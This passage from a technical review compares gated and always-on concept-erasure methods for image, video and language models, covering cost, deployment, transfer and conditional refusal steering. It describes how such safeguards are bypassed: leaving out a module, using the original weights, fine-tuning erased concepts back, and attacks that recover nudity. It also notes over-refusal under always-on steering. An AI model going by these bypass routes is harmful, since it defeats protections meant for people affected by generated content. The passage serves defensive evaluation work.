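Let D be the average difference between images before and after the edit for prompts without the target. With true labels, D is zero, so the share of the possible benefit that the learned gate achieves is:

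1 − D_learned / D_always-on

With FID as a rough substitute for D, SPM's gate achieved 38% of the possible benefit for Snoopy and 61% for legislators in the test with anchoring. An image-by-image measure such as LPIPS would be a better substitute.

For gates that work on tokens or image positions, the true labels would have to mark the relevant words or regions, and the test should include prompts that combine the target with other content. Nudity can appear without any hint in the prompt, so its labels should come from the unedited model's images.

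Gates like CPE's, which train together with the correction, need a second comparison. Switching off such a gate after training would be unfair because the adapter has learned to rely on it. Researchers should also train an ungated version and tune both with equal effort. They should try several correction strengths and compare specificity at equal efficacy, first with one module and then with 10 and 50.

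The researchers would also need about 1,100 target prompts per setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% leak rate from a 4% one at the usual 5% significance level.

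## What does a gated module cost to run, and where can it be deployed?

A merged LoRA adapter adds no running time, but a gated module can't be merged permanently, so its extra calculations run whenever the model generates an image. If the gate is simple, most of the added time comes from keeping the module separate rather than from the gate's check.

How often the extra calculations must run depends on the design. SPM's gate value stays the same for a whole generation, so software could merge the adapters at that strength, generate the image and undo the merge, if all images in the batch share a prompt. CPE's gate values and corrected keys and values depend only on the text, so software can compute them once and reuse them at all 50 denoising steps. GLoCE and GRACE respond to the unfinished image, which changes at every step, so they have to run throughout.

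### The break-even point for SPM

Lyu and colleagues measured generation times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The plain model took 3 seconds per image, and a model with c SPMs took 3 + 0.15c seconds. One SPM adds 5% to the generation time, and 20 SPMs double it to 6 seconds.

The formula doesn't separate the extra time taken by the gate from that taken by the adapters. The adapters probably account for most of it, because each one runs in every linear and convolutional layer at every step, while the gate needs only one text comparison per concept, before the first step.

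It is still surprising that an SPM adds 5% to the time when it adds only 0.05% to the parameters. A likely reason is that a GPU needs some time to start each operation, however small, and 20 separate adapters mean a great many small operations. Software could avoid this by combining the adapters. If the columns of V_reg and V_sig are the 20 pairs of vectors for a layer, the total correction is:

V_sig · diag(γ) · V_regᵀx

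diag(γ) is a matrix with the 20 gate values on its diagonal. The layer then needs two multiplications by thin matrices, however many concepts there are, so the time should grow much more slowly than in the formula.

SPM can take less total training time than ESD because its modules also work on closely related models, while ESD has to be trained again for each model. Training takes 1.2 GPU-hours per concept with SPM and 0.7 with ESD, so erasing 20 concepts from five closely related models takes 24 GPU-hours with SPM and 70 with ESD. But SPM adds 3 seconds to each image, which cancels the 46 GPU-hours saved after 55,200 images, or about 11,000 per model. A service that generates one image per second would produce 55,200 images in about 15 hours.

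Lyu and colleagues report that SPM takes 65.1% less time than ESD in this case, but their total includes only 60 images per model. For c concepts and n models, the break-even number of images is:

3,600 × (0.7cn − 1.2c) / 0.15c = 24,000 × (0.7n − 1.2)

The number of concepts cancels out, so only the number of models matters:

| Models | GPU-hours saved in training (20 concepts) | Images until the saving is used up |
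|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | no saving |
| 2 | 4 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 46 | 55,200 |
| 10 | 116 | 139,200 |

These results depend heavily on which training times are used. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which presents NLCE, reports that preparing ten concepts takes 6,900 seconds with SPM and 540 seconds with ESD. The formulas from Lyu and colleagues give 43,200 seconds for SPM and 25,200 for ESD. With the NLCE figures, a developer would need at least 13 models before SPM saved any training time. A closed-form edit such as SPEED, which erased 100 celebrities in five seconds, leaves SPM practically no training time to save.

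A hard gate could change the calculation in favour of gating, because software can skip a module whose gate is closed. Suppose each of the 20 gates opens for 1% of prompts and the adapters account for all of the extra time. The average extra time then falls from 3 seconds per image to 0.03, and the saving from five models offsets it for about 5.5 million images. SPM's own gate has no threshold, so its adapters rarely switch off completely, and a developer would have to add a threshold and accept some missed detections.

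### What the check costs

Checking internal features can take very little computation. In GRACE, Gong and colleagues compute the gate at every adapter layer and denoising step. With ten directions and 640 features, projecting onto the target's subspace takes 6,400 multiplications, while an ordinary layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs performs 409,600 at every image position. The gate's arithmetic is therefore a tiny part of the total, even with seven layers and 50 steps, although starting the many small operations still takes time.

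Checks that run the large network again need far more compute. SLD makes a third noise prediction at each step, which should make generation take about 1.5 times as long. NLCE runs the U-Net a second time, which should roughly double the generation time.

Some methods also run the network backwards to calculate how changing the input would alter the result. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) presents a method that does this three times per image, at steps 0, 10 and 20. On an L40S GPU, this method took about 1.3 times as long as the one it extends, which edits only the text embedding.

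Two sets of timings with ten erased concepts allow a rough comparison. The A100 times come from the NLCE paper. The A40 times come from the original evaluation of AdaVD, the gated method that Upman and colleagues extend. Their CARE paper reproduces these times. ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation and MACE change the weights, so they should run as fast as the original model. The relative times use ESD as the baseline for the A100 and Concept Ablation for the A40.

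| Method | A100, seconds per image | Relative time | A40, seconds per image | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2.2 | 1.0 | – | – |
| UCE | 2.3 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | – | – | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| MACE | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| AdaVD | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| GLoCE | 4.1 | 1.9 | – | – |
| NLCE | 5.0 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SPM | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| SLD | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

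The A40 is generally the slower GPU, yet its times are shorter, so the two tests must have used different settings. Only the relative times are worth comparing, and even these differ between the tests. MACE's 3.8 seconds on the A100 is suspicious because its finished model contains no separate modules. On the A40, MACE takes the same time as Concept Ablation, as expected. SLD's relative time is 1.6 on the A40, close to the expected 1.5, but 2.5 on the A100.

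SPM took about twice as long as a weight edit in both tests, whereas the formula from Lyu and colleagues predicts only 1.5 times as long for ten concepts. CARE's more careful erasure direction adds only 0.7% to AdaVD's generation time.

GLoCE nearly doubled the generation time in the NLCE test. Lee and colleagues describe its extra computation as negligible, but the figures they give in support are for memory and preparation. At each image position, GLoCE evaluates the gates for all the targets and then applies only the correction with the highest gate value, which may be one reason for the slowdown.

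Total times can hide these differences when they cover few images. The NLCE paper reports totals of 530 seconds for NLCE and 562 for ESD, each covering preparation and ten images. NLCE needs 60 seconds less preparation but 2.8 seconds more per image, so ESD becomes faster overall after about 21 images.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) tested three methods that intervene during generation, TraSCE, SAFREE and SAEUron, on SDXL-Turbo, a fast model that takes 0.68 seconds per image. The methods added between 14.4% and 125.8% to this time, or about $110 to $960 per million images, which implies a price of about $4 per GPU-hour. At that price, 20 SPMs would cost about $3,300 per million images, based on the extra 3 seconds per image that Lyu and colleagues measured. The paper proposes a weight edit with no running cost, so high costs for other methods favour its proposal, but its arithmetic is easy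 to check.

A check that takes a fixed amount of time also slows a fast model proportionally more. A tenth of a second adds about 3% to the generation time of a three-second image, but about 15% on SDXL-Turbo.

### Memory and preparation

Memory is rarely an obstacle. An SPM for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 1.7 MB, so 20 of them need 34 MB. GLoCE's modules are smaller, with about 100,000 parameters per concept, or 0.011% of the model. Erasing 50 celebrities adds 0.55%, erasing the 12 keywords for nudity adds 0.13%, and erasing 100 artistic styles adds 0.8%. GLoCE's 16 directions for the target don't increase the memory needed to run the module, because developers can multiply the matrices in advance and store only the smaller result.

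Lee and colleagues needed about two minutes per concept to fit GLoCE on an A6000 GPU, or 1.67 hours for 50 celebrities. In the same comparison, MACE took 2 hours, ESD 4 hours and UCE 0.1 hours.

### When software leaves out the gate

A gate works only if the software that runs the model supports it. CivitAI, a website where people share image models and generate pictures, publishes a version of the SPM code with the original instructions, which describe three ways to generate images. Two of them, a demonstration notebook and a popular web interface that loads SPMs as ordinary LoRA modules, run an SPM as an always-on adapter. According to the instructions, the gate is not active in these two, and SPMs will affect other concepts more.

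The damage can be considerable, as the direct test of SPM showed. The main GLoCE paper includes a similar test, with 50 celebrities erased and two people in each prompt. Removing the gate reduced the detector's recognition of the celebrity who had not been erased from 95.17% of images to 74.83%. Recognition of the erased celebrity fell slightly, from 1.17% to 0.67%. This test isolates the gate's effect better than the comparison with LEACE does, and it shows that the gate accounts for much of GLoCE's specificity.

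CivitAI's use of SPM has no gate either. According to its repository, the company trains several SPMs on different concepts and merges them into one, as users do with LoRAs. It uses the merged SPM to stop its on-site generator from producing sexual images of children and what it calls toxic mature content. A merged model has the same weights for every prompt, so it can't apply SPM's gate values, which change with the prompt.

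The description is undated, but it must be from December 2023 or later, because that is when SPM was released. It is evidence that a company has used SPM in this way, but it may not describe how CivitAI moderates its generator today.

CivitAI says that merging makes its moderation more adaptable and effective. Merging also saves running time and rules out missed detections, since no gate has to detect the concept first. For sexual images of children, a missed detection does far more harm than altering an innocent picture, so giving up the gate's specificity may be sensible. However, merging several modules can make them interfere with each other, as averaging LoRA adapters did in the MACE experiments. CivitAI therefore advises developers to test the combined model on every concept and adjust the merging process.

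### Hosted services and released weights

A gated module is easiest to protect on a hosted service, where users send prompts and receive images but the company controls the code. Users can try to get around the gate, but they can't switch it off. The company pays for the extra time on every image, so the break-even calculation is most relevant here.

With released weights, anyone can leave out a separate module, often just by not loading a file, no matter how accurate its gate is. Merging the correction into the weights before release prevents this, but the protection is still limited. If the original weights are already public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, users can download those instead. A merged edit is more useful if the developer applies it before the first release and never publishes the original weights.

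Even then, people who have the edited weights can train them further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested whether this brings back concepts that UCE or ESD has erased. They used two kinds of light fine-tuning:

- DreamBooth is a personalisation method that links a new word to a few example pictures. They applied it to pictures of the erased concept.
- A reversed version of ESD trains the model to move towards the concept instead of away from it.

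The erased concepts often returned with convincing visual quality after little training. Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppressed the concepts but did not fully remove the model's ability to generate them.

The DreamBooth test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because DreamBooth can also teach a model a concept that wasn't in its training data, such as a user's dog. The erased concept's return may reflect new learning as well as surviving knowledge. For a developer who releases weights, the result is discouraging either way, since the edited model can produce the erased concept again. The training target for reversed ESD seems to come from the original model, and an attacker who had that model wouldn't need to repair the edited one.

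A merged LoRA adapter is also just a change to the weights, so it is probably no harder to undo by fine-tuning than UCE or ESD. Leaving out a separate module takes almost no effort, while reversing a merged one takes example pictures or another training target, some computing time and some skill.

### Adding, removing and transferring modules

Separate modules are convenient when the list of forbidden concepts changes. If an artist permits the use of her style, the developer can delete one module and get the original behaviour back exactly. A developer who merged the adapter can do this only by keeping the original weights or the adapter's matrices. A service can also load different modules for different customers or countries. With merged edits, it would need a version of the model for each set of rules, and a full copy of the weights is about 2,000 times as large as one SPM.

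Separate modules once had a clear advantage in how quickly a developer could add a concept, but fast weight edits have reduced it. *HOSE* (2026) divides an edit into a calculation that the developer does once and a short step for each new concept. That step takes five seconds, while the slowest method in the same comparison takes 193 minutes per concept. *GrOCE* (2025), which uses a precomputed graph of related concepts, reports a preparation time of 1.73 seconds for ten concepts, compared with 3.59 seconds for AdaVD, 6.14 for SPEED and 389 for MACE. A developer who needs to block something quickly therefore doesn't have to choose a gated module.

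When the same weights are edited repeatedly, a new edit can disturb earlier ones. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) presents CEASE, a method for repeated edits, and tests it on a sequence of 100 celebrities in five random orders. Each request takes about 13 seconds, compared with minutes for training-based methods, so 100 requests take about 22 minutes. In the same experiments, Sculpting Memory, a competing method, still produced realistic photographs after many edits, but their subjects were unrelated to either the target or the surrogate.

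Separate modules don't overwrite each other's weights, but small corrections from several modules can add up and affect images for unrelated prompts, as the earlier results for SPM and GRACE show. Developers therefore need to retest the whole set after adding a module, though they don't need to retrain the old ones.

Gated modules transfer best between closely related models. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them without further training on version 1.5 and three popular community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. In their sample images, the targets disappear while other content remains. These models have layers of the same size and similar weights, so a direction that represents Snoopy in one probably represents much the same thing in another. However, the main evidence is visual and doesn't include error rates for the transferred gates.

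A model with a different architecture needs a new module. CivitAI's repository has separate training settings for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Pony Diffusion, and CivitAI recommends 20 GB of GPU memory for training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 48 GB for SDXL. Gong and colleagues calculate GRACE's sensitive subspaces and train its adapters separately for each base model.

Gates based on internal features are likely to be harder to transfer between models than gates based on the prompt. SPM's gate uses only the text and CLIP, so it can stay the same when the image model changes, although the adapter still has to fit the new U-Net. GLoCE's threshold comes from one model's features. Fine-tuning that model may shift the features enough that the gate misses the target concept or activates on other content. A developer should at least check the threshold after fine-tuning and may have to fit it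 again, which takes about two minutes per concept.

SPM saves training time only if its trained modules transfer successfully to other models. If developers had to train new SPMs for each model, each concept would take 1.2 GPU-hours per model, compared with 0.7 for ESD. SPM would then take longer both to train and to run, and only its better preservation of other concepts could justify the extra time.

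## Do gated designs work in newer image models, video models and language models?

Gates can work in all of these models, but developers usually have to adapt them to each architecture. Most published gates depend on details of Stable Diffusion 1.x, such as its cross-attention layers or its 50 denoising steps. Always-on methods from the same period also lose much of their effect in newer models, so the gate isn't necessarily the cause of a gated method's poor result there.

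### What changes in a flow-matching transformer

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a technique called flow matching. In training, each noisy latent z lies on a straight line between an image's latent z_0 and pure noise n:

z = z_0 + σ(n − z_0)

The noise level σ falls from 1 to 0 during generation, and the model predicts the velocity v = n − z_0, where n is the noise and z_0 is the clean latent. Subtracting σv from the current latent z gives a preview of the finished image at any step, ẑ_0 = z − σv. A gate that inspects previews, like the one in *Concept Corrector*, therefore needs only a different formula to compute them.

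Gates inside the network are harder to adapt. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers for the prompt. Text and image tokens form one sequence and attend to each other, so a module like CPE has to attach somewhere else. Each image position still attends to each word, so attention maps are still available. EraseAnything, an always-on LoRA method for FLUX, uses these maps in its training loss, and a spatial gate could use them too.

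FLUX also uses a second text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP. A gate like SPM's can still compare CLIP embeddings as a separate check, but T5 may pass on details of the prompt that CLIP misses.

### GLoCE on FLUX

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, argue that GLoCE is too closely tied to the U-Net to work well in flow-matching models. They adapted it to FLUX.1-dev and counted exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts. The table also includes their own gated method, DVE:

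| Method | Design | Exposed body parts | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 605 | – |
| GLoCE | Gated | 512 | 15 |
| ESD | Always-on | 506 | 16 |
| SLD, maximum | Nearly always-on | 362 | 40 |
| MACE | Always-on | 256 | 58 |
| EraseAnything | Always-on | 199 | 67 |
| UCE | Always-on | 173 | 71 |
| DVE | Gated | 146 | 76 |

GLoCE removed a much smaller share of exposed body parts on FLUX than in its developers' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it removed 99%. It also barely changed ordinary images on FLUX, with a CLIP score of 30.42 compared with 30.85 for the unedited model. The gate may have stayed closed, or the correction may have been too weak.

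Zhang and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were presenting a rival method. They ran GLoCE with its default settings but tuned SLD's, which lowered SLD's count from 362 to 218 but visibly reduced image quality. They also compared settings for DVE on the same I2P prompts they used for the main test.

Another reason for caution is that ESD, which has no gate, did only slightly better than GLoCE in the same test. When Ziv and Sharif tuned ESD for the same FLUX model, it reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 25.6% to 5.7%. Their test used different prompts and detection thresholds, but settings clearly matter a lot. GLoCE's formula needs only a feature vector for each image position, which a transformer also provides, and GRACE's developers have tested their feature-based gate on FLUX. The first test therefore shows that GLoCE's default settings fail on FLUX,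 but not that gates based on internal features can't work there.

### A gate based on velocity

DVE's gate uses the model's predicted velocities instead of its layers. At each step, the model makes one prediction for the user's prompt, one for the target concept ("nudity") and one for a surrogate ("dressed"). With velocities measured from noise towards the image, the method calculates:

d = v_surrogate − v_target, s = v_user · d / ‖d‖

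The score s is negative when the user's prompt moves the image towards the target. If s is below a threshold τ, the method adds γ(τ − s) times the unit vector d/‖d‖ to the user's velocity. Otherwise it leaves the velocity unchanged.

The standard settings are τ = −15 and γ = 3. The correction is zero at the threshold and grows steadily as the score falls below it. At s = −16, the correction is 3 and raises the score only to −13. At s = −25, the correction is 30 and raises the score to 5, so the image now moves away from the target.

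Zhang and colleagues also ran the method without this selective step, adding γd to every velocity:

| Setting | Exposed body parts | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 605 | 30.87 | 21.32 |
| No gate, γ = 2 | 22 | 24.83 | 41.54 |
| τ = 0, γ = 2 | 155 | 30.18 | 21.91 |
| τ = 0, γ = 3 | 52 | 28.60 | 23.66 |
| τ = −15, γ = 3 | 146 | 30.04 | 21.70 |

The ungated version erased the most nudity but badly damaged ordinary images. The gated version with a stronger correction (τ = 0, γ = 3) came fairly close to the same erasure with far less damage. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the selective step also changes the size of the correction.

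The gate protected other objects less well when several targets were erased. With one object erased by DVE, a classifier recognised 86.3% of the objects the model should have kept, compared with 88.3% for the unedited model. With three erased, DVE's figure fell to 71.7%. ESD's fell from 83.3% to 67.2%, so DVE still preserved more objects, but its side effects accumulated almost as quickly as ESD's.

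The two extra predictions triple the generation time, from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds per image. Storing average values of d in advance reduces the time to 5.49 seconds, but 226 exposed body parts remain and the FID rises to 25.27. Applying the correction in only the first 8 of 28 steps takes 8.56 seconds and leaves 212 exposed parts.

### Few-step models

Developers make few-step models by distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slower "teacher". Ziv and Sharif tested whether erasure still works in the students. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is the student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and Ziv and Sharif distilled a student from FLUX Dev themselves, using a lighter technique. None of the erasure methods they tested has a gate. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity:

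| Edit | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev | FLUX student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |
| SPEED | – | 28.9 | – | 30.8 |
| DICE | – | 3.2 | – | 5.3 |

Both students produced more nudity than their teachers before any edit, and every method that Ziv and Sharif tested on both a teacher and its student was less effective on the student. SPEED had hardly any effect, although it rivalled gated methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

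Ziv and Sharif found that the training gradients for speed and erasure are nearly at right angles, which is evidence against the explanation that the two goals require opposite changes to the weights. They instead point to two properties of heavily distilled models. Small changes to the weights or the latent alter the student's predictions about two to five times as much as in a comparable slower model. The student's concept direction, v(z, c) − v(z, ∅), also differs from the slower model's. For nudity, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and 0.07 for FLUX Schnell, whose actual teacher is unknown. The directions probably differ because distillation builds guidance into the prompt-based prediction but not the empty-prompt one.

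ESD trains on this direction. EBSG also uses it to determine whether its gate opens, and SLD and DVE make similar comparisons. A gate of this kind would probably need a new threshold for a student model, and even then it might not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Few-step models also leave little time for detection. In the *Concept Corrector* experiments, a single check worked best after 20% of the process. A four-step model produces its first preview after 25% of its steps, and a one-step model has no later step in which to correct the image. GRACE's timing factor, which rises over about six steps, would also need rescaling. A prompt-based gate avoids these timing problems because it runs before generation starts.

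DICE, Ziv and Sharif's method, shows that a LoRA adapter can work in a few-step model if its training suits that model. DICE trains the adapter on latents spread evenly along the line from noise to image, instead of mostly on very noisy ones, and penalises changes to the student's original predictions. The adapter is always on. A developer could in principle keep it separate and add a prompt-based gate, but Ziv and Sharif didn't test this. DICE is also far from secure, since UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 26.5 to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

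Separate modules may have an advantage here because they can be trained on the teacher and then loaded into the student. When Ziv and Sharif did this with an EraseAnything adapter, it erased more than one trained directly on the student, though less than it did on the teacher.

### FADE: gated adapters on top of an always-on edit

A video model adds another difficulty, because the target may disappear from most of a clip but return in a few frames. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, address this with a combination of both designs. (This is not the team behind SPEED or MapRoute.) They work mainly with Wan2.1, an openly released video model, and add two parts to it:

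1. An always-on edit like UCE's changes the key and value matrices for all targets at once. It takes about a minute to compute. The edit applies fully while the layout forms, then fades to a fifth of its strength as details appear, but never switches off.
2. Each target gets its own LoRA adapter, which removes what the first edit leaves behind. A gate computed once from the prompt sets the adapter's strength.

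The gate compares every token in the prompt with every token in the concept's name and keeps the highest cosine similarity, sim:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sim − τ)/T))

The threshold τ and the width T differ between concepts. The software skips the adapter if g is below 0.05. For "church" (τ = 0.336, T = 0.020), it does so below a similarity of about 0.28. The gate for "golf ball" (τ = 0.320, T = 0.067) is much more gradual, so its adapter stays partly active down to about 0.12.

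An automatic procedure sets these values from 30 prompts about the target and a larger set of other prompts, including ones about the other targets. If the scores of the two sets are well separated, the threshold is halfway between their medians. If they are closer together, the threshold is the score that 90% of the other prompts stay below, so the remaining 10% open the gate more than halfway. If the scores barely differ, the procedure disables the adapter. This happened with the tench, a fish that Wan2.1 draws as a duck even without the adapter.

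Li and colleagues state that most harmless prompts activate no adapter, but they don't report a false-trigger rate. They acknowledge that "an English garden" can activate the adapter for the English springer, a dog breed, because both contain the word "English". The shorter name "spaniel" would avoid this but would also match other spaniels.

The always-on edit stays in the model even when no adapter is active, so harmless prompts don't get exactly the original behaviour. The edit also offers little protection when detection misses a target, because the targets remain largely visible with the edit alone.

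The adapters contain a second gate, which helps with the returning frames. This gate is a 290-parameter network that scales part of the correction based on the frame number and the denoising step. It can't detect a target because it has no information about the prompt or the picture. It acts as a schedule, trained to reduce errors in the frames where the target shows most.

### What FADE gains from each part

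In the main test, Li and colleagues erased 16 concepts from one model: ten types of object, five painters' styles and nudity. The table gives the share of frames in which a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over all the objects except the tench. FVD is the video equivalent of FID.

| Method | Erased objects recognised (%) | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.8 | 147.3 |
| UCE | 71.6 | 181.2 |
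| ESD-u | 63.5 | 253.9 |
| MACE | 54.0 | 210.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 158.8 |

The image methods removed less than a third of the objects' presence even though they changed the videos considerably. VideoEraser, designed for video, did much better, but FADE erased more and changed the videos less. Human raters in a blinded study ranked the methods the same way, scoring FADE 5 and VideoEraser 15 on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better.

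Nudity was harder to erase. NudeNet flagged 84% of frames from the unedited model, 42% with VideoEraser and 19% with FADE. After Li and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, a detector still recognised them 6.4% of the time. It recognised ten other celebrities 86.1% of the time, down from 90.8% before the edit.

They also removed individual parts of the method. The third column below is a clip's highest single-frame recognition score minus its average, so a large gap means the target briefly reappeared.

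| Version | Erased objects recognised (%) | Gap between peak and average | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| Without the frame gate | 4.2 | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| One shared adapter, no prompt gates | 1.8 | 0.9 | 729.1 |
| Without the always-on edit | 17.1 | 8.2 | 225.0 |

A single always-on adapter erased the targets most completely but ruined the model's other videos. This is strong evidence against using one shared adapter for 16 concepts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt gates. The shared adapter also lacked separate training for each concept, in which the other targets serve as examples to leave unchanged. A fairer comparison would keep the 16 adapters and set all their gates to 1.

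In FADE, the two designs complement each other. Removing the always-on edit made both erasure and video quality worse. Without it, the adapters had to do all the erasure starting from the original model, and they did more damage.

The cutoff also saves time. When no adapter is active, each denoising step takes 7.29 seconds, the same as in the unedited model, and two active adapters add 4.5%. In contrast, SPM's adapters slow down every generation.

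Four standard attacks recovered nudity in 7.4 to 32.1% of cases, compared with 52.2 to 93.3% for the unedited model. Li and colleagues didn't test attacks that search for prompts that keep the gates closed.

### Language models: deciding when to refuse

Developers can make a language model refuse a request by changing its activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Standard activation steering adds the same vector v to an activation h for every prompt:

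h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the correction, which is equally large for every prompt, unlike a LoRA correction. A gate therefore matters more here than in most image methods.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add such a gate. (This is not the team behind CPE and GLoCE.) Their method, CAST, uses a second vector c, which represents a type of request such as hate speech:

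h′ = h + g·αv, where g = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is the cosine similarity. The score simplifies to |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), which is GRACE's measure E with a single direction. Like GLoCE's gate, it does not depend on the sign. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection.

The direction c for harmful requests comes from 4,050 generated harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired with ordinary instructions. Principal component analysis finds the direction that best captures the differences in their activations. The direction v comes from a similar analysis of examples of refusals and compliant answers. A search over layers and thresholds selects where the check takes place. The model's weights stay the same, and most of the experiments take less than an hour to replicate.

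Once the gate opens, it stays open for the rest of the response, like EBSG's trigger. The check can also respond to text the model has already generated, so the gate can still open if a response turns harmful after a harmless prompt.

Lee and colleagues report that always-on steering makes models refuse harmless prompts too, while CAST mostly limits refusals to harmful ones. In their example, Qwen 1.5 Chat (1.8 billion parameters) refused to name two countries that use the euro when steering was always on. With CAST it answered, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. It refused to write a story that romanticised suicide under both methods.

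Developers can combine several conditions, for example to refuse either adult content or social stereotypes. They can also reverse a condition, so that a legal assistant refuses everything that isn't about legal advice. If the detector then fails to recognise a legal question, the assistant refuses a legitimate user instead of letting harmful content through.

A later method, *AlphaSteer* (2025), starts from the same always-on formula but adds a null-space constraint, the principle behind SPEED. The constraint is meant to make the correction zero for harmless inputs, so that the method doesn't need a separate gate.

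### Language models: forgetting on demand

Unlearning aims to make a language model behave as if it had never learned certain information. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) handles a series of unlearning requests with a LoRA adapter that stays separate from the original model. Detectors estimate how likely an input is to belong to the data from earlier requests, and this estimate determines how strongly the adapter is applied. This soft gate, like the one in Gaussian Core LoRA, is based on a distribution of examples instead of a concept's name.

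The detectors use RoBERTa, which is much smaller than current language models and has trouble with long or complex inputs. They could therefore miss a question about forgotten information inside a long document. The paper proposes using the main model as the detector instead. This is possible because the original model can still run without the adapter, whereas a merged adapter would change the representations that the detector needs.

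*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes a method that corrupts a prompt's embeddings before the model processes them, instead of adding an adapter. It does this only when a classifier decides that the prompt concerns information the model should forget. An always-on version would corrupt every prompt, so the method depends entirely on its classifier.

In a small experiment in the paper on how a model interprets corrupted prompts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was told to repeat four prompts, one about Harry Potter and three about potentially dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It could repeat the original prompts exactly. When they were corrupted, it could still give an answer but could no longer repeat the question. The information remains in the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the classifier can still get it.

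### Which findings carry over?

Comparing texts seems to cause much the same problems in different kinds of models. Whole-prompt similarity was too weak a signal for SPM's Van Gogh prompt, and it also worked poorly when Li and colleagues tried it in a video model with a different text encoder. They tested four ways of reducing a prompt to one vector, and the typical scores for target and harmless prompts differed by less than 0.025. Comparing individual tokens raised the difference above 0.04 for all five concepts they tested, but it also allows a single shared word to open the gate, as "English" does in FADE and "Bill" can in SPM.

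The location of a module depends much more on the architecture. Li and colleagues applied FADE to four video models that combine text and video in three different ways. They edited different layers in each type and recalculated the gate thresholds, but kept the other adapter settings. FADE reduced the objects' presence by 87 to 94%. The increase in FVD varied more, from 7.8% for the smaller Wan2.1 model to 17.2% for HunyuanVideo-1.5.

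Thresholds sometimes transfer between similar models. DVE's settings for FLUX also reduced exposed body parts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 277 to 77. Changing the threshold from −15 to 0 reduced them to 41, with only slightly lower CLIP scores. In CAST, a harmful prompt may score above the threshold in one layer and below it in another, so the direction of the comparison can also change. Developers therefore need labelled prompts for each new model to fit the gate and measure its errors.
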